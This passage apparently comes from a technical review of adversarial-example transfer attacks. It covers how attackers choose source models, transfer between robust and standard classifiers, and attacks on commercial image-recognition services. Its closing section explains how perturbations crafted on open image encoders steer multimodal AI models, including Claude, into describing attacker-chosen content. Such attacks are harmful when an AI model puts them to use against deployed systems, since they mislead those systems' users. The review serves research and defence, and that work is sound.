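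The best source also varied by image. No source was best on more than about 60% of images, and that maximum fell as the number of candidates grew. Any single published score per model is limited because it cannot reflect these differences. Choosing a good source also didn't make up for a weak attack. With plain PGD, FiT scored −0.01, although the best possible choice scored 0.29. All these scores assume that the attacker can find the smallest sufficient change along the chosen direction, which in practice takes a few more queries.

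Levy and colleagues rank adversarial examples instead of source models. The attacker makes the examples on one model, runs them through three others, and averages those models' confidence in the correct class. The attacker then sends the examples with the lowest average to the target. The top-ranked examples transferred almost as often as the best examples the attacker could have picked with access to the target, and in some settings all the top-ranked examples succeeded. Two simpler rankings, based only on the source model's response to the unaltered image, helped in 45 of 100 combinations, and only for the single top-ranked example.

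This seems to contradict Katzir and Elovici, who concluded that nobody can predict whether a given example will transfer. But an attacker can pick the easiest of a thousand images unless they have to disguise a particular photograph. The test models must also resemble the target. In another of Katzir and Elovici's experiments, examples' transfer rates to convolutional networks and to random forests had a correlation of only 0.24.

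An attacker can also combine several sources instead of choosing one. In tests by Maho and colleagues, three sources chosen by FiT scored 0.56 against one target, while 20 random sources scored 0.47. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) choose a new set of 4 from 20 models as the attack proceeds, which gave 8.5% higher transfer than existing attacks with the same computing resources. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) selects object detectors whose gradients are least similar to one another, so that the group covers more of the ways a target might work. This selection requires access only to the attacker's own models.

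### Limits of correlations across existing models

Published models are not independent observations. The 48 models that Maho and colleagues compared belong to 15 families, and 47 of them come from one software library. Three models from one family may share a training recipe as well as a design, so they provide less evidence than three unrelated models would. The regressions by Zhang and colleagues have a related weakness because they include the same method at several similar strengths.

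Pooling model families can reverse the relationship between accuracy and transfer. Suppose three convolutional networks have accuracies of 75%, 77% and 79% and transfer rates of 50%, 54% and 58%, while three transformers have accuracies of 81%, 83% and 85% and transfer rates of 20%, 24% and 28%. Within each family, transfer rises with accuracy. Across all six models, the correlation is −0.76 because the transformers are more accurate but transfer less well to the chosen targets. An attacker who relied on the pooled correlation would choose the least accurate model, which has the lowest transfer rate of the three convolutional networks.

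A high correlation may also hold only for the models it was measured on. A stricter test would fit the relationship on some families of source and target models, then use it to choose sources from a held-out family to attack held-out targets.

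## Tests between robust and standard models

The usefulness of a robust source depends partly on whether the target is also robust. In the first-order formula, the increase in the target's loss is proportional to the length of the target's gradient and to the cosine between the two models' gradients. The cosine is the same whichever model is the source, but robust models usually have shorter gradients.

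In this invented example, each standard model's gradient has a component of 3 along a coarse pattern that all models share and 4 along a fine pattern of its own. Each robust model's gradient has a component of 1 along the coarse pattern and none along the fine ones. The attack has an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5.

| Source | Target | Length of target's gradient | Cosine | Rise in target's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
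| Standard | Standard | 5 | 0.36 | 0.9 |
| Robust | Standard | 5 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Standard | Robust | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Robust | Robust | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

An attack from a standard source on a robust target has the least effect, because it uses most of its budget on a fine pattern that does not affect the target. An attack between two robust models wastes none of its budget, but the budget must be large because the target responds weakly. Real standard models also share some fine patterns, which would help attacks from standard sources on standard targets.

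### Weak transfer to robust targets

Springer and colleagues used their ResNet-50 sources to attack ImageNet networks adversarially trained with an $\ell_2$ budget of 3. They used the same targeted attack as before, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 16/255. Adversarial examples from the standard source did not transfer, even though their $\ell_2$ length could reach eight times the targets' training budget. Transfer success rose substantially as the source became more robust, whereas against standard convolutional targets it had peaked at a source training budget of only 0.1.

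Adversarial examples can transfer poorly in both directions between a standard model and a fully robust one of the same architecture when the perturbation budget is small. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* tested attacks between a standard and a robust ResNet-50, using ten PGD steps and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255. The standard source fooled the robust target on 0.4% of images, and the robust source fooled the standard target on 5.6%. Six attacks designed for better transfer hardly helped, reaching at most 2.2% and 6.4%, respectively. At the same budget, though in a different set-up, Gubri and colleagues' standard ResNet-50 fooled another standard ResNet-50 45.3% of the time.

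The same paper tested four robust ImageNet classifiers against one another. Each cell below gives the untargeted success rate at 4/255, then at 16/255. Where the source and target are the same model, the figures are for direct attacks.

| Robust source | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 32.2%, 88.2% | 1.4%, 19.8% | 8.4%, 51.4% | 3.6%, 39.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 6.8%, 36.6% | 14.2%, 63.0% | 7.4%, 36.8% | 5.0%, 37.8% |
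| ViT-B | 7.4%, 41.4% | 1.6%, 16.4% | 42.0%, 95.2% | 5.4%, 56.8% |
| Swin-B | 7.0%, 34.8% | 2.2%, 19.8% | 13.6%, 54.6% | 32.4%, 92.4% |

Transferred attacks had an average success rate of only 5.8% at a budget of 4/255 and 37.2% at 16/255, partly because these targets also resist direct attacks. Transferred attacks were 19% as successful as the average direct attack at 4/255 and 44% as successful at 16/255. The larger budget therefore made the targets easier to fool and also raised the success of transferred attacks relative to direct ones. Architecture still mattered, since the two highest transfer rates at 16/255 were between the two transformers.

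Transfer was also weak among the defended CIFAR-10 models that Fenaux and colleagues tested.

### The four-way comparison

Awad and colleagues found much stronger transfer between robust models. They made adversarial examples on small versions of four architectures (DenseNet-121, EfficientNet-B0, MobileNetV2 and ViT-Tiny) and tested them on eight larger networks. Every source and target came in a standard and a robust version, which gives 32 source-target pairs for each of the four combinations of standard and robust models. The test set had 2,000 ImageNet images, two per class.

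The attack averages the source's gradient over 20 brightness levels between a black image and the current one, and adds momentum. Awad and colleagues chose it because plain PGD had transferred poorly between convolutional networks and transformers in a preliminary test.

The robust targets were less accurate to begin with, so the last column gives the share of their original accuracy that they lost.

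| Source | Target | Average accuracy before the attack | Average accuracy under attack | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 78.3% | 32.9% | 58% |
| Robust | Standard | 78.3% | 26.6% | 66% |
| Standard | Robust | 64.3% | 48.1% | 25% |
| Robust | Robust | 64.3% | 13.2% | 80% |

The four combinations rank in the same order by either measure. Switching from a standard to a robust source made a modest difference against standard targets and a very large one against robust targets.

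Adversarial examples from the robust version of a source transferred better than those from the standard version in all 32 comparisons against robust targets and in 27 of 32 against standard targets. Three of the five exceptions were pairs from the same family, such as DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-201, where the target's accuracy fell to 8.45% with the standard source and 11.95% with the robust one. Another was EfficientNet-B0 against MobileNetV3, whose design borrows from EfficientNet. Closely related standard models probably share fine patterns that a robust source doesn't rely on.

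The attack budget behind the 80% drop was eight times the targets' training budget of 2/255, so the drop does not mean that adversarial training gave them no protection. Awad and colleagues' results for direct PGD attacks provide a comparison for the transferred attacks. The figures below are averages for the same eight robust architectures, but the direct attacks used a larger set of test images.

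| Attack on the robust targets | Average accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Direct, 1/255 | 51% |
| Transferred from standard sources, 16/255 | 48% |
| Direct, 2/255 | 36% |
| Transferred from robust sources, 16/255 | 13% |
| Direct, 5/255 | 10% |

Attacks from a robust source did slightly less damage than direct attacks with a third of the budget, while attacks from a standard source did about as much as direct attacks with a sixteenth of the budget. Adversarial training therefore protected the target models well against standard sources, even when the attack budget was far larger than the one used in training.

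To explain the results, Awad and colleagues looked at which pixels most influenced the predictions of a standard and a robust DenseNet-121. In a picture of an ostrich, the robust version relied on the head, body and legs, while the standard version relied on feather texture and patches of background. An attack on the robust version would then change parts of the bird that other models also use. This explanation fits the transfer results, but it rests on a few example images. They did not test whether adversarial examples transfer better between models that rely on more similar pixels.

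### Targets trained with very small budgets

Even a slightly robust target can resist a standard source. Zhang and colleagues attacked VGG-16 targets adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 with $\ell_2$ budgets of 0.01 and 0.05. Spread evenly over an image, a perturbation of size 0.05 changes each pixel value by less than a quarter of a brightness level. The table gives untargeted and then targeted success rates for several ResNet-18 sources.

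| Source training | Target trained at 0.01 | Target trained at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 51.3%, 20.2% | 22.5%, 4.8% |
| Same as the target | 77.0%, 43.0% | 69.6%, 35.5% |
| Penalty on the weight gradient | 77.1%, 32.6% | 40.4%, 9.6% |
| SAM and Jacobian penalty | 89.2%, 58.8% | 47.1%, 15.1% |

Raising the target's training budget from 0.01 to 0.05 more than halved the standard source's success rate but lowered the matched source's by only about 7 points. Gradient similarity at the original image explains little of the standard source's difficulty, because the mean cosine between its gradients and those of an adversarially trained VGG-16 was almost as high as with a standard VGG-16. A more likely cause is that the standard source's gradient turns later in the attack, in directions that have little effect on a robust target.

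*Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* attributes to Mądry and colleagues the assumption that the most dangerous source has the same architecture and training procedure as the target. Zhang and colleagues' results contradict this assumption even for robust targets. Against the target trained at 0.01, SAM with a Jacobian penalty beat a source trained the same way as the target. They report that SAM combined with one of the two input penalties was best against every target. For the target trained at 0.05, that must have been the penalty on the input gradient. A source can therefore transfer well to a robust target without training on adversarial examples, if its training makes it smooth in some other way.

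### Shared weakness or damage to the image?

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* objects that untargeted attacks at 16/255 may simply damage the image, and this objection applies to Awad and colleagues' test. The paper shows how much results depend on the perturbation budget and the attacker's goal. It attacked three standard networks with adversarial examples made on a standard ResNet-50, using plain PGD and OPS, the strongest of the six attacks designed for transfer.

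| Test | Plain PGD | OPS |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, 16/255 | 6.2% | 71.9% |
| Untargeted, 4/255 | 2.8% | 14.3% |
| Targeted, 16/255 | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Targeted, 4/255 | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Changing the source had as large an effect as changing the attack. Plain PGD on a robust Swin-B fooled standard targets 78.5% of the time with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The paper takes this as a sign that the test is too permissive. It recommends smaller budgets, targeted attacks, and tests between standard and robust models of the same architecture.

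These precautions are sensible, but the drop at 4/255 does not prove that the successes at 16/255 came from general damage. A perturbation in a direction that both models are sensitive to would also fail if it were too small to reach the target's decision boundary. Size alone can't explain the successes either. In Awad and colleagues' tests, perturbations from standard and robust sources had the same maximum size, but robust targets lost 25% of their accuracy to those from standard sources and 80% to those from robust sources.

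Robust source models may produce perturbations with larger, more visible structure, which would disrupt almost any classifier. One could check this by adding each perturbation to a different photograph. If it still fooled the target model, the damage would be general, but if it worked only on its original photograph, the two models would probably be sensitive to the same features of that image. These explanations may be harder to separate for robust models than for standard ones, because a change that weakens the visible features of a dog both damages the picture and exploits a sensitivity the models share.

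### Sensitivity maps

To look for shared weaknesses without relying on success rates, the paper compares the models' gradients in simplified form. An adversarial sensitivity map gives each pixel value one of three labels:

$$m_i=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } |g_i|\le 10^{-5}\\ \mathrm{sgn}(g_i) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $g_i$ is the input gradient at that pixel value. The similarity of two models is the cosine between their maps, averaged over 100 images. For example, the maps (+1, −1, 0, +1) and (+1, −1, +1, 0) agree at two places and have a cosine of 0.67.

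The average cosine similarity was close to zero between standard classifiers and between standard and robust ones, but positive for every pair of robust classifiers. Transfer rates, divided by each target's vulnerability to direct attack, followed the same pattern. This is reasonable evidence that the robust classifiers share a sensitivity, because the signs of two unrelated gradients would agree about as often as they disagree. However, the fixed threshold is a weakness, because multiplying a model's loss by ten would change its map without changing the attack.

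### Purifiers and robust encoders

Adversarial training is one of the three families of defence in the paper. Another is purification, which is meant to remove the perturbation before the image reaches a standard classifier. The simplest purifiers blur or compress the image. Others use a diffusion model, which adds noise to the image and then removes it, ideally together with the perturbation.

The paper's attack, PGDTransfer, runs PGD through a lightweight diffusion purifier and the classifier together. The purifier is random, so each step averages the loss over five runs. The table lists untargeted success at 4/255 against some of the eight purifiers tested, next to the error rate without an attack. The plain PGD column gives results for attacking only the classifier.

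| Target purifier | No attack | Plain PGD | PGDTransfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur with noise | 11.0% | 32.8% | 96.2% |
| JPEG compression | 10.6% | 19.4% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure (diffusion) | 4.8% | 6.0% | 63.6% |
| SSNI (diffusion) | 2.2% | 6.2% | 91.2% |
| Average of all eight | 7.3% | 16.5% | 79.5% |

Targeted attacks at 16/255 succeeded 80.9% of the time on average, so damage to the image doesn't explain these results. Success depended heavily on the source purifier, and fell to 7.8% against DiffPure when the source was Gaussian blur. According to the paper, a strong purifier leaves few changes an attacker can use, and most of those also survive weaker purifiers, whereas an attack made through a weak purifier relies on changes that a stronger one removes.

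However, this transfer is much easier than transfer between separately trained classifiers, because the source and target used the same ResNet-50 after the purifier, so the attacker knew the classifier's weights exactly. The paper did this to isolate the purifier's effect, but the 79.5% figure doesn't measure how often the attack would work on a purified classifier that the attacker had never seen.

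The purifiers' sensitivity maps are also weaker evidence than the classifiers' maps. Their labels record how the output responds to noise added to the input, rather than the direction of a gradient. A location gets +1 if the purifier's output still depends on the noise, −1 if the output always shifts in the same direction, and 0 if it hardly changes. Two purifiers that both give most locations the label −1 will have similar maps even if they disagree about where the sensitive locations are. If each labelled a random 80% of locations −1 and the rest +1, the expected cosine would be 0.36.

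The third family is robust image encoders inside systems that answer questions about pictures. With a perturbation limit of 4/255, adversarial examples made with the standard CLIP encoder fooled systems with robust encoders at most 0.6% of the time. Examples made with one robust encoder fooled systems with a different one 6.0% to 11.8% of the time, compared with 12.8% to 13.8% for direct attacks. The robust encoders are fine-tuned versions of CLIP, so inherited weights may have helped, but examples made with CLIP itself rarely transferred, so a shared origin was not enough.

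### Do robust models become more alike?

If robust models share weaknesses, they may also have learned similar representations. Jones and colleagues (2022) tested this in *If you've trained one you've trained them all*, using the same kind of constructed image as Ilyas and colleagues. They built each image to match a chosen photograph in one network's representation, then checked whether the two were also similar in a second network's representation.

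This test is stricter than comparing two networks' responses to ordinary photographs, where features occur together. If one network recognises dogs by their fur and another by their ears, both may respond similarly to every real dog. An image altered to have only the fur would reveal the difference. By this test, networks with different architectures were much less similar than researchers had thought, but their similarity increased with their robustness.

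The overlap was also asymmetric. Robust networks' representations overlapped with those of many standard networks, but the reverse was less true. A post on the work, *a better index of similarity*, adds that making one network more robust increased its similarity to every other architecture, whatever the other network's robustness. The asymmetry resembles the transfer results, in which robust sources worked better against standard targets than standard sources did against robust ones.

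*Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) compared networks' invariances, the changes to an image that do not affect a network, and found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10. Two ResNets with the same kind of training shared many invariances, but a standard and a robust ResNet shared fewer. After adversarial training, even ResNets and VGGs had many invariances in common.

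Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, retested the claim that robust models converge. They compared pairs of models with equal $\ell_2$ training budgets, up to 3 on ImageNet and 1 on CIFAR-10, and added three similarity measures to the one Jones and colleagues had used. With constructed images, similarity rose with robustness on every dataset. With ordinary images, it rose clearly on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet the only measure that rose significantly was the one that compares which images each network places closest together.

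The models' predictions on ordinary images agreed less often as robustness increased. Lower accuracy probably explains some of this. Two models agree on 64% of images when both are 80% accurate and on 36% when both are 60% accurate, assuming their errors are independent and never fall on the same wrong class. Klabunde and colleagues traced the disagreement to the final classification layer and found that retraining this layer made the predictions more similar.

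The results with constructed images are more relevant to transfer than agreement on ordinary photographs, because an attack also changes an image to suit one particular network. Differences in the final layer could still matter, since a perturbation that moves two robust models' representations in the same direction might lead them to different wrong answers. That would reduce transfer more for targeted attacks than for untargeted ones.

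### Budgets, norms and kinds of defence

The studies of robust pairs disagree less once their attack budgets are taken into account. RobustBench ranks ImageNet models at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255. If the four robust classifiers above were also trained at that budget, the attacks between them with an average success rate of 5.8% used the training budget, and those with an average of 37.2% used four times as much. Awad and colleagues attacked at eight times the training budget, and their robust targets lost 80% of their accuracy. The studies also used different attacks and models, so this is not a controlled comparison, but success also rose with the budget when the same four classifiers were tested at two budgets.

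The ratio of the attack budget to the target's training budget does not explain why standard sources transfer poorly to robust targets. Springer and colleagues' robust targets had an $\ell_2$ training budget of 3, which is about 2/255 per pixel value when spread evenly over the image. That is close to Awad and colleagues' training budget of 2/255, and both groups attacked at 16/255. Standard sources transferred poorly in both studies. The ratio was larger still in Zhang and colleagues' work, where the smallest attack budget, 4/255, was about 17 times the evenly spread training budget of the target trained at 0.05. Yet the standard source fooled that target only 22.5% of the time. A larger attack budget is of limited use if the source's gradient points towards changes that have little effect on the target.

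Such conversions between norms are rough, because a model trained with an $\ell_2$ budget also becomes robust to changes concentrated in a few pixels. Two models trained with the same average change per pixel may therefore be robust to different attacks.

The kind of defence matters too. Adversarial training makes a classifier less sensitive to many fine patterns, while a purifier is meant to remove them from the input and leaves the classifier unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* tested transfer only within each kind of defence, so its high success rates against purifiers are no reason to expect that an attack made through a purifier would fool an adversarially trained classifier, or vice versa.

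## Tests on commercial image-recognition services

In the tests described so far, the researchers could inspect the target model, even if the imagined attacker could not. Companies such as Google and Amazon sell image-recognition services that take a customer's picture and return a list of labels, each with a confidence score. Outsiders don't know the model's architecture, its training data or how the company processes an image before classifying it. The model may also be far larger than any source model a researcher could train, and it takes full-size photographs, so results from datasets of tiny images such as MNIST and CIFAR-10 may not carry over.

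### When has a service been fooled?

Commercial services usually return several labels per image from their own lists, which are much longer than the known list from which a laboratory classifier picks one answer. In an example from *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Amazon Rekognition labelled an ordinary photograph of a baseball "Sports" (91.7%), "Sphere" (86.7%) and "Baseball" (78.9%). All three are reasonable, but a researcher who looked only at the top label would count the photograph as misclassified before any attack.

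Suppose a service's top label for a picture is "baseball", and after an attack it returns "dog" at 61%, "sports" at 55% and "baseball" at 40%. Researchers could score this response in several ways.

| Condition for success | Result |
|---|---|
| The top label changes | Fooled |
| "Baseball" disappears from the list | Not fooled |
| "Baseball" falls below 50% | Fooled |
| "Baseball" and "sports" both fall below 50% | Not fooled |

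If the attacker wanted the label "dog", then under the last rule this would be both a targeted success and an untargeted failure. That cannot happen with a laboratory classifier that returns a single label.

Published success rates are hard to compare because papers define a successful attack differently. *Learning to Learn Transferable Attack* (2021) required the original top label to disappear from Google's list, and its best attack succeeded on 42% of 100 images. *StyLess* (2023) required only a change in the top label and reports 85.2% success on 1,000 images. Both used a ResNet-50 as the source, but because the success rules and the attacks both differed, the two figures don't show which attack is better. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* tested Baidu's service and measured success by both the top label and the top five. It used only 60 images, so a lead of 5 percentage points amounts to three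 images.

In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao and colleagues dealt with the problem in two steps. First, they read each service's responses to unaltered images and listed by hand the labels that should count as correct for each class. According to the paper's slides, the list for "engine" includes "Van" and "Car", and the list for "baseball" includes "Athlete". Second, they ignored labels with a confidence below 50% on AWS and Google, or below 10% on Alibaba and Baidu, which give many labels low scores.

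An altered image counts as misclassified if the service returns no acceptable label for its true class, and as matched if the service returns a label equivalent to the source model's wrong answer. A list of accepted labels that is too broad lowers the misclassification rate and raises the matching rate, and a list that is too short does the opposite.

### Twenty source models and four services

Mao and colleagues attacked Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu Cloud with adversarial examples generated on 20 source models. Eighteen were ResNets, one for each combination of depth (18, 34 or 50 layers), pretraining (ImageNet or none) and training data (plain, augmented or adversarial). The other two were a VGG-16 and an Inception v3. Pairing each model with each of nine attack algorithms gave 180 settings, and applying every setting to the same 200 photographs from ten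 ImageNet classes produced 36,000 adversarial examples. A second experiment attacked gender classification on the three services that offered it.

The next table gives the average results for the ResNet sources on the object task. It also shows how often random noise of the same maximum size made each service fail.

| Service | Misclassified | Matched | Misclassified with random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
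| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% | 39.1% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% | 36.7% |
| AWS | 7.1% | 3.8% | 16.5% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 9.7% | 25.4% |

Mao and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank the services, because the figures depend on the ten classes, the lists of acceptable labels and the thresholds.

They fitted linear regressions to the ResNet results to separate the influence of each choice. The table below shows the estimated effect of each change to the source model, in percentage points.

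| Change to the source | Objects, misclassified | Objects, matched | Women labelled as men | Men labelled as women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | −1.8 | +2.0 | +1.9 | +1.3 |
| Adversarial training | +1.0 | +0.7 | −2.1 | −1.6 |
| Augmentation | +0.4 | −0.6 | +0.8 | +1.0 |
| 50 layers instead of 18 | +0.2 | +0.1 | −1.9 | −2.0 |

Pretraining, adversarial training and augmentation together accounted for only 1% to 7% of the variation in each rate. The choice of attack accounted for a further 14% to 34%.

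The effects also varied from one combination to another. Adversarial training lowered the rate at which services labelled women as men by 3.3 points when the source was a ResNet-18 without pretraining, but had almost no effect when it was a ResNet-50. The rate for men showed no clear difference like this. Mao and colleagues concluded that these interactions are "highly chaotic and task-specific" and that finding a good source takes trial and error.

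They found no architecture that was best overall, whereas Su and colleagues found that VGG networks were clearly the best sources. But they also compared VGGs of four depths, and adversarial examples made with VGG-16 had a misclassification rate about 8 points higher than those made with the other three, which were almost equal. They tested only one model at each depth, so VGG-16's lead may come from chance differences in training.

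### Why the source seemed to matter so little

The noise results suggest one explanation, which is that the large perturbations hid differences between sources. For each photograph, Mao and colleagues randomly added or subtracted 0.1 at every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. They tried up to 1,000 patterns and stopped when one fooled the source. This noise made every service fail more often than the average attack did, even though it uses no gradients. At this budget, about 25/255, the misclassification rate probably measures general damage to the image as well as shared weaknesses.

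Averaging over the nine attacks could also hide them. Three of the nine (DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner and a related method) search for the smallest change that fools the source, and such changes rarely transfer. If a better source added 3 points under the other six attacks and none under these three, the average gain would be only 2 points.

Some of the irregular interactions may also come from how Mao and colleagues trained the pretrained sources. For the object task, they retrained only the last layer, so adversarial training and augmentation could not change the features those sources had already learned. The regression for ResNet-18 fits this explanation. With pretraining, the increase in misclassification rate from augmentation fell from 1.4 points to zero, and the increase in matching rate from adversarial training fell from 2.2 points to 0.6. In the gender task, where they retrained every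 layer, pretraining did not weaken either effect in this way.

The object regressions treat 648 measurements as independent, although they come from only 18 ResNets. Measurements from the same source model share its quirks, so the data provide much weaker evidence about sources than about attacks. Effects of one or two points could reflect chance differences between training runs.

### The test with mild adversarial training

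Zhang and colleagues used Mao and colleagues' code to test their own ImageNette source models, all ResNet-50s, on AWS, Baidu and Alibaba. They attacked with plain PGD. Each cell gives the success rate at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, then at 16/255. The training budgets are measured in $\ell_2$.

| Service and attack | Standard source | Adversarial, budget 1 | Adversarial, budget 5 | Mixup | CutMix | SAM and gradient penalty |
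|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, untargeted | 9.4%, 13.4% | 9.6%, 24.0% | 7.8%, 16.0% | 8.6%, 10.8% | 8.0%, 10.8% | 11.0%, 28.4% |
| Baidu, untargeted | 30.0%, 53.8% | 38.2%, 60.4% | 22.2%, 53.4% | 20.4%, 39.6% | 19.4%, 35.0% | 54.2%, 63.8% |
| Alibaba, untargeted | 18.6%, 52.2% | 35.0%, 82.6% | 15.6%, 60.0% | 12.4%, 33.8% | 12.4%, 29.2% | 55.8%, 93.4% |
| AWS, targeted | 23.0%, 23.8% | 24.8%, 33.2% | 22.0%, 27.6% | 20.4%, 23.8% | 22.2%, 23.0% | 29.2%, 36.2% |
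| Baidu, targeted | 11.6%, 16.6% | 14.8%, 27.6% | 11.0%, 17.0% | 9.6%, 15.0% | 10.0%, 11.2% | 16.8%, 28.0% |
| Alibaba, targeted | 2.6%, 6.4% | 3.6%, 13.8% | 1.2%, 5.0% | 1.4%, 2.8% | 1.2%, 3.0% | 9.8%, 18.0% |

The mildly trained source beat the standard one in all 12 comparisons, by as much as 30 points. The strongly trained source did worse than the mildly trained one in all 12. It also did worse than the standard source in all six comparisons at 8/255, but better in four of the six at 16/255. Strong adversarial training therefore cancelled most of the benefit of mild training.

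Training the source model with Mixup or CutMix lowered the attack's success rate in almost all cases, as it had in the laboratory. SAM with a gradient penalty performed best in 10 of the 12 comparisons, which suggests that attackers can do better by using laboratory results to choose a source model than by trial and error.

Small differences in the table are not reliable. Every rate is a multiple of 0.2%, which suggests 500 images per test, so the mildly trained source's lead on AWS at 8/255 probably comes from a single image. The table also has no error bars for variation between training runs.

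The targeted results on AWS show the scoring problem again. At 8/255, the standard source's targeted rate was more than twice its untargeted rate, and doubling the attack budget barely changed the targeted rate. Many of the images may have matched a label on the target class's list without any attack. Scoring the unaltered images the same way would show how many.

### Do the two studies contradict each other?

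Zhang and colleagues say their results contradict Mao and colleagues' finding that adversarial training and augmentation are not strongly correlated with transfer. The two studies tested different things, so their results conflict less than this claim suggests.

| | Mao and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | ResNets of three depths, VGG, Inception | ResNet-50 |
| Adversarial training | On or off | Off, budget 1, budget 5 |
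| Augmentation | Colour changes, shifts, rotations, flips, perspective | Mixup, CutMix, Cutout, label smoothing |
| Attacks | Nine | Plain PGD |
| Attack budget | About 25/255 | 8/255 and 16/255 |

Transfer rises and then falls as the adversarial training budget grows, but Mao and colleagues used adversarial training at only one setting. A single setting can look helpful, harmful or neutral depending on where it falls on that curve, and averaging over other conditions can hide any effect that remains. In Zhang and colleagues' untargeted tests, the source trained at a budget of 5 was on average 4.1 points worse than the standard source at an attack budget of 8/255 and 3.3 points better at 16/255. Averaged over both attack budgets, it was only 0.4 points worse, while the source trained at 1 was 12.1 points better.

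In Mao and colleagues' gender results, adversarial training lowered both error rates. Both reductions were significant at the 1% level, though the shared source models make that significance uncertain. The training budget may have been too large for the task, but other differences between the two tasks could also explain the reductions.

The two studies' findings on augmentation conflict little, because Mao and colleagues used transformations that keep an image's label, whereas mixup and CutMix change it. Cutout, which also keeps the label, had much smaller effects than mixup and CutMix in Zhang and colleagues' tests. For example, its untargeted rates on AWS were 9.6% and 13.0%, compared with 9.4% and 13.4% for the standard source.

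Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence about mild adversarial training because they varied its budget and used smaller attacks. Mao and colleagues covered more attacks and architectures, and their results still show that an attacker cannot assume a source chosen for one task will suit another. Neither study tested mild adversarial training on Google's service or with a source other than a ResNet.

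### Later tests of targeted attacks

Mao and colleagues counted a match when the service repeated the source model's mistake, and found matching rates of 3% to 10%. These rates understate what a targeted attack can do, because most of their attacks did not aim for a particular class. Later tests chose the class in advance.

*Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) counted an attack as successful if the chosen class, or one with a similar meaning, appeared among the ten labels from Google's service. With a ResNet-50 source, its attack succeeded on 342 of 500 images, compared with 232 for an existing method. *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective* (2022) shows Google's service labelling altered pictures of a hamster and an arctic fox as corn.

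*S$^4$ST* (2024) attacked Google, Baidu and Microsoft's Azure, using 100 images and five target labels. The average success rate was 69.6% with a single ResNet-50 as the source model and 91.7% with several source models together. None of the unaltered images sent to Baidu received a target label, so accidental matches cannot explain the results there.

These tests show that commercial services are vulnerable to targeted attacks, but they provide little evidence about which single source model is best, because they mostly vary the attack and keep the source fixed. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) used 20 source models and changed Google's top label on 91% of images, but this result doesn't measure transfer alone, because the attack was adjusted using the service's responses, averaging 2.9 queries per image.

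Researchers also cannot find out why one source works better than another, because the services hide their gradients. Mao and colleagues had to use their own VGG-16 as the target to test Demontis and colleagues' finding that targets with larger input gradients are easier to fool. Their results agreed with the finding, but they could not check whether it holds for the services.

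## Tests with large pretrained encoders against multimodal models

A vision-language model, also called a multimodal model, takes an image and a question and outputs sentences instead of labels. Commercial GPT, Claude and Gemini models accept images this way, and their makers keep the weights private. But many vision-language models contain a pretrained image encoder, and anyone can download similar encoders, so an attacker can use an encoder alone as the source model.

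### From image to answer

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* writes a vision-language model as

$$F(x,q)=h\big(p(e(x)),\,q\big)$$

The encoder $e$ turns the image $x$ into vectors. The projector $p$, often a small network, converts these vectors into a form that the language model $h$ can process alongside the question $q$. A transformer encoder typically produces one vector for the whole image and one for each patch.

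The best-known encoder is CLIP, which stands for contrastive language-image pretraining. It learns from images paired with captions, using one encoder for images and another for text. For image $j$ in a batch, with image vector $u_j$ and caption vectors $v_k$, half of the training loss is

$$-\log\frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(u_j,v_j)/\tau\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(u_j,v_k)/\tau\big)}$$

where sim measures similarity and $\tau$ is a learned constant. The other half matches each caption to the images in the same way. If an image has a similarity of 0.3 with its own caption and 0.2 with each of two others, and $\tau$ is 0.05, CLIP gives the right caption a probability of 79%. Training raises this probability, so images with similar captions end up with similar vectors.

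The usual targeted attack chooses a goal image $x_t$ that shows what the attacker wants the model to describe. It then looks for a small change that makes the source encoder $e_F$ give the two images similar vectors:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \cos\big(e_F(x+\delta),\,e_F(x_t)\big)$$

This resembles the attack on fine-tuned classifiers that matched a parent model's frozen layers. For the same reason, if the encoder represents the altered image and the goal image closely enough, a target with the same encoder will describe them the same way. If the target has a different encoder, the attack works only to the extent that both encoders represent the same images as similar.

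### How researchers judge success

An image description has no single correct label, so most studies ask another language model to judge it. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, used GPT-6.1 Sol to score how well the target model's answer matched the goal image, and counted a score of 0.3 as a success. They also counted how many human-written keywords for the goal image the answer matched. Their attack, M-Attack-V2, succeeded on 97% of images against Claude Sonnet 5.5, but the answer matched every keyword only 48% of the time.

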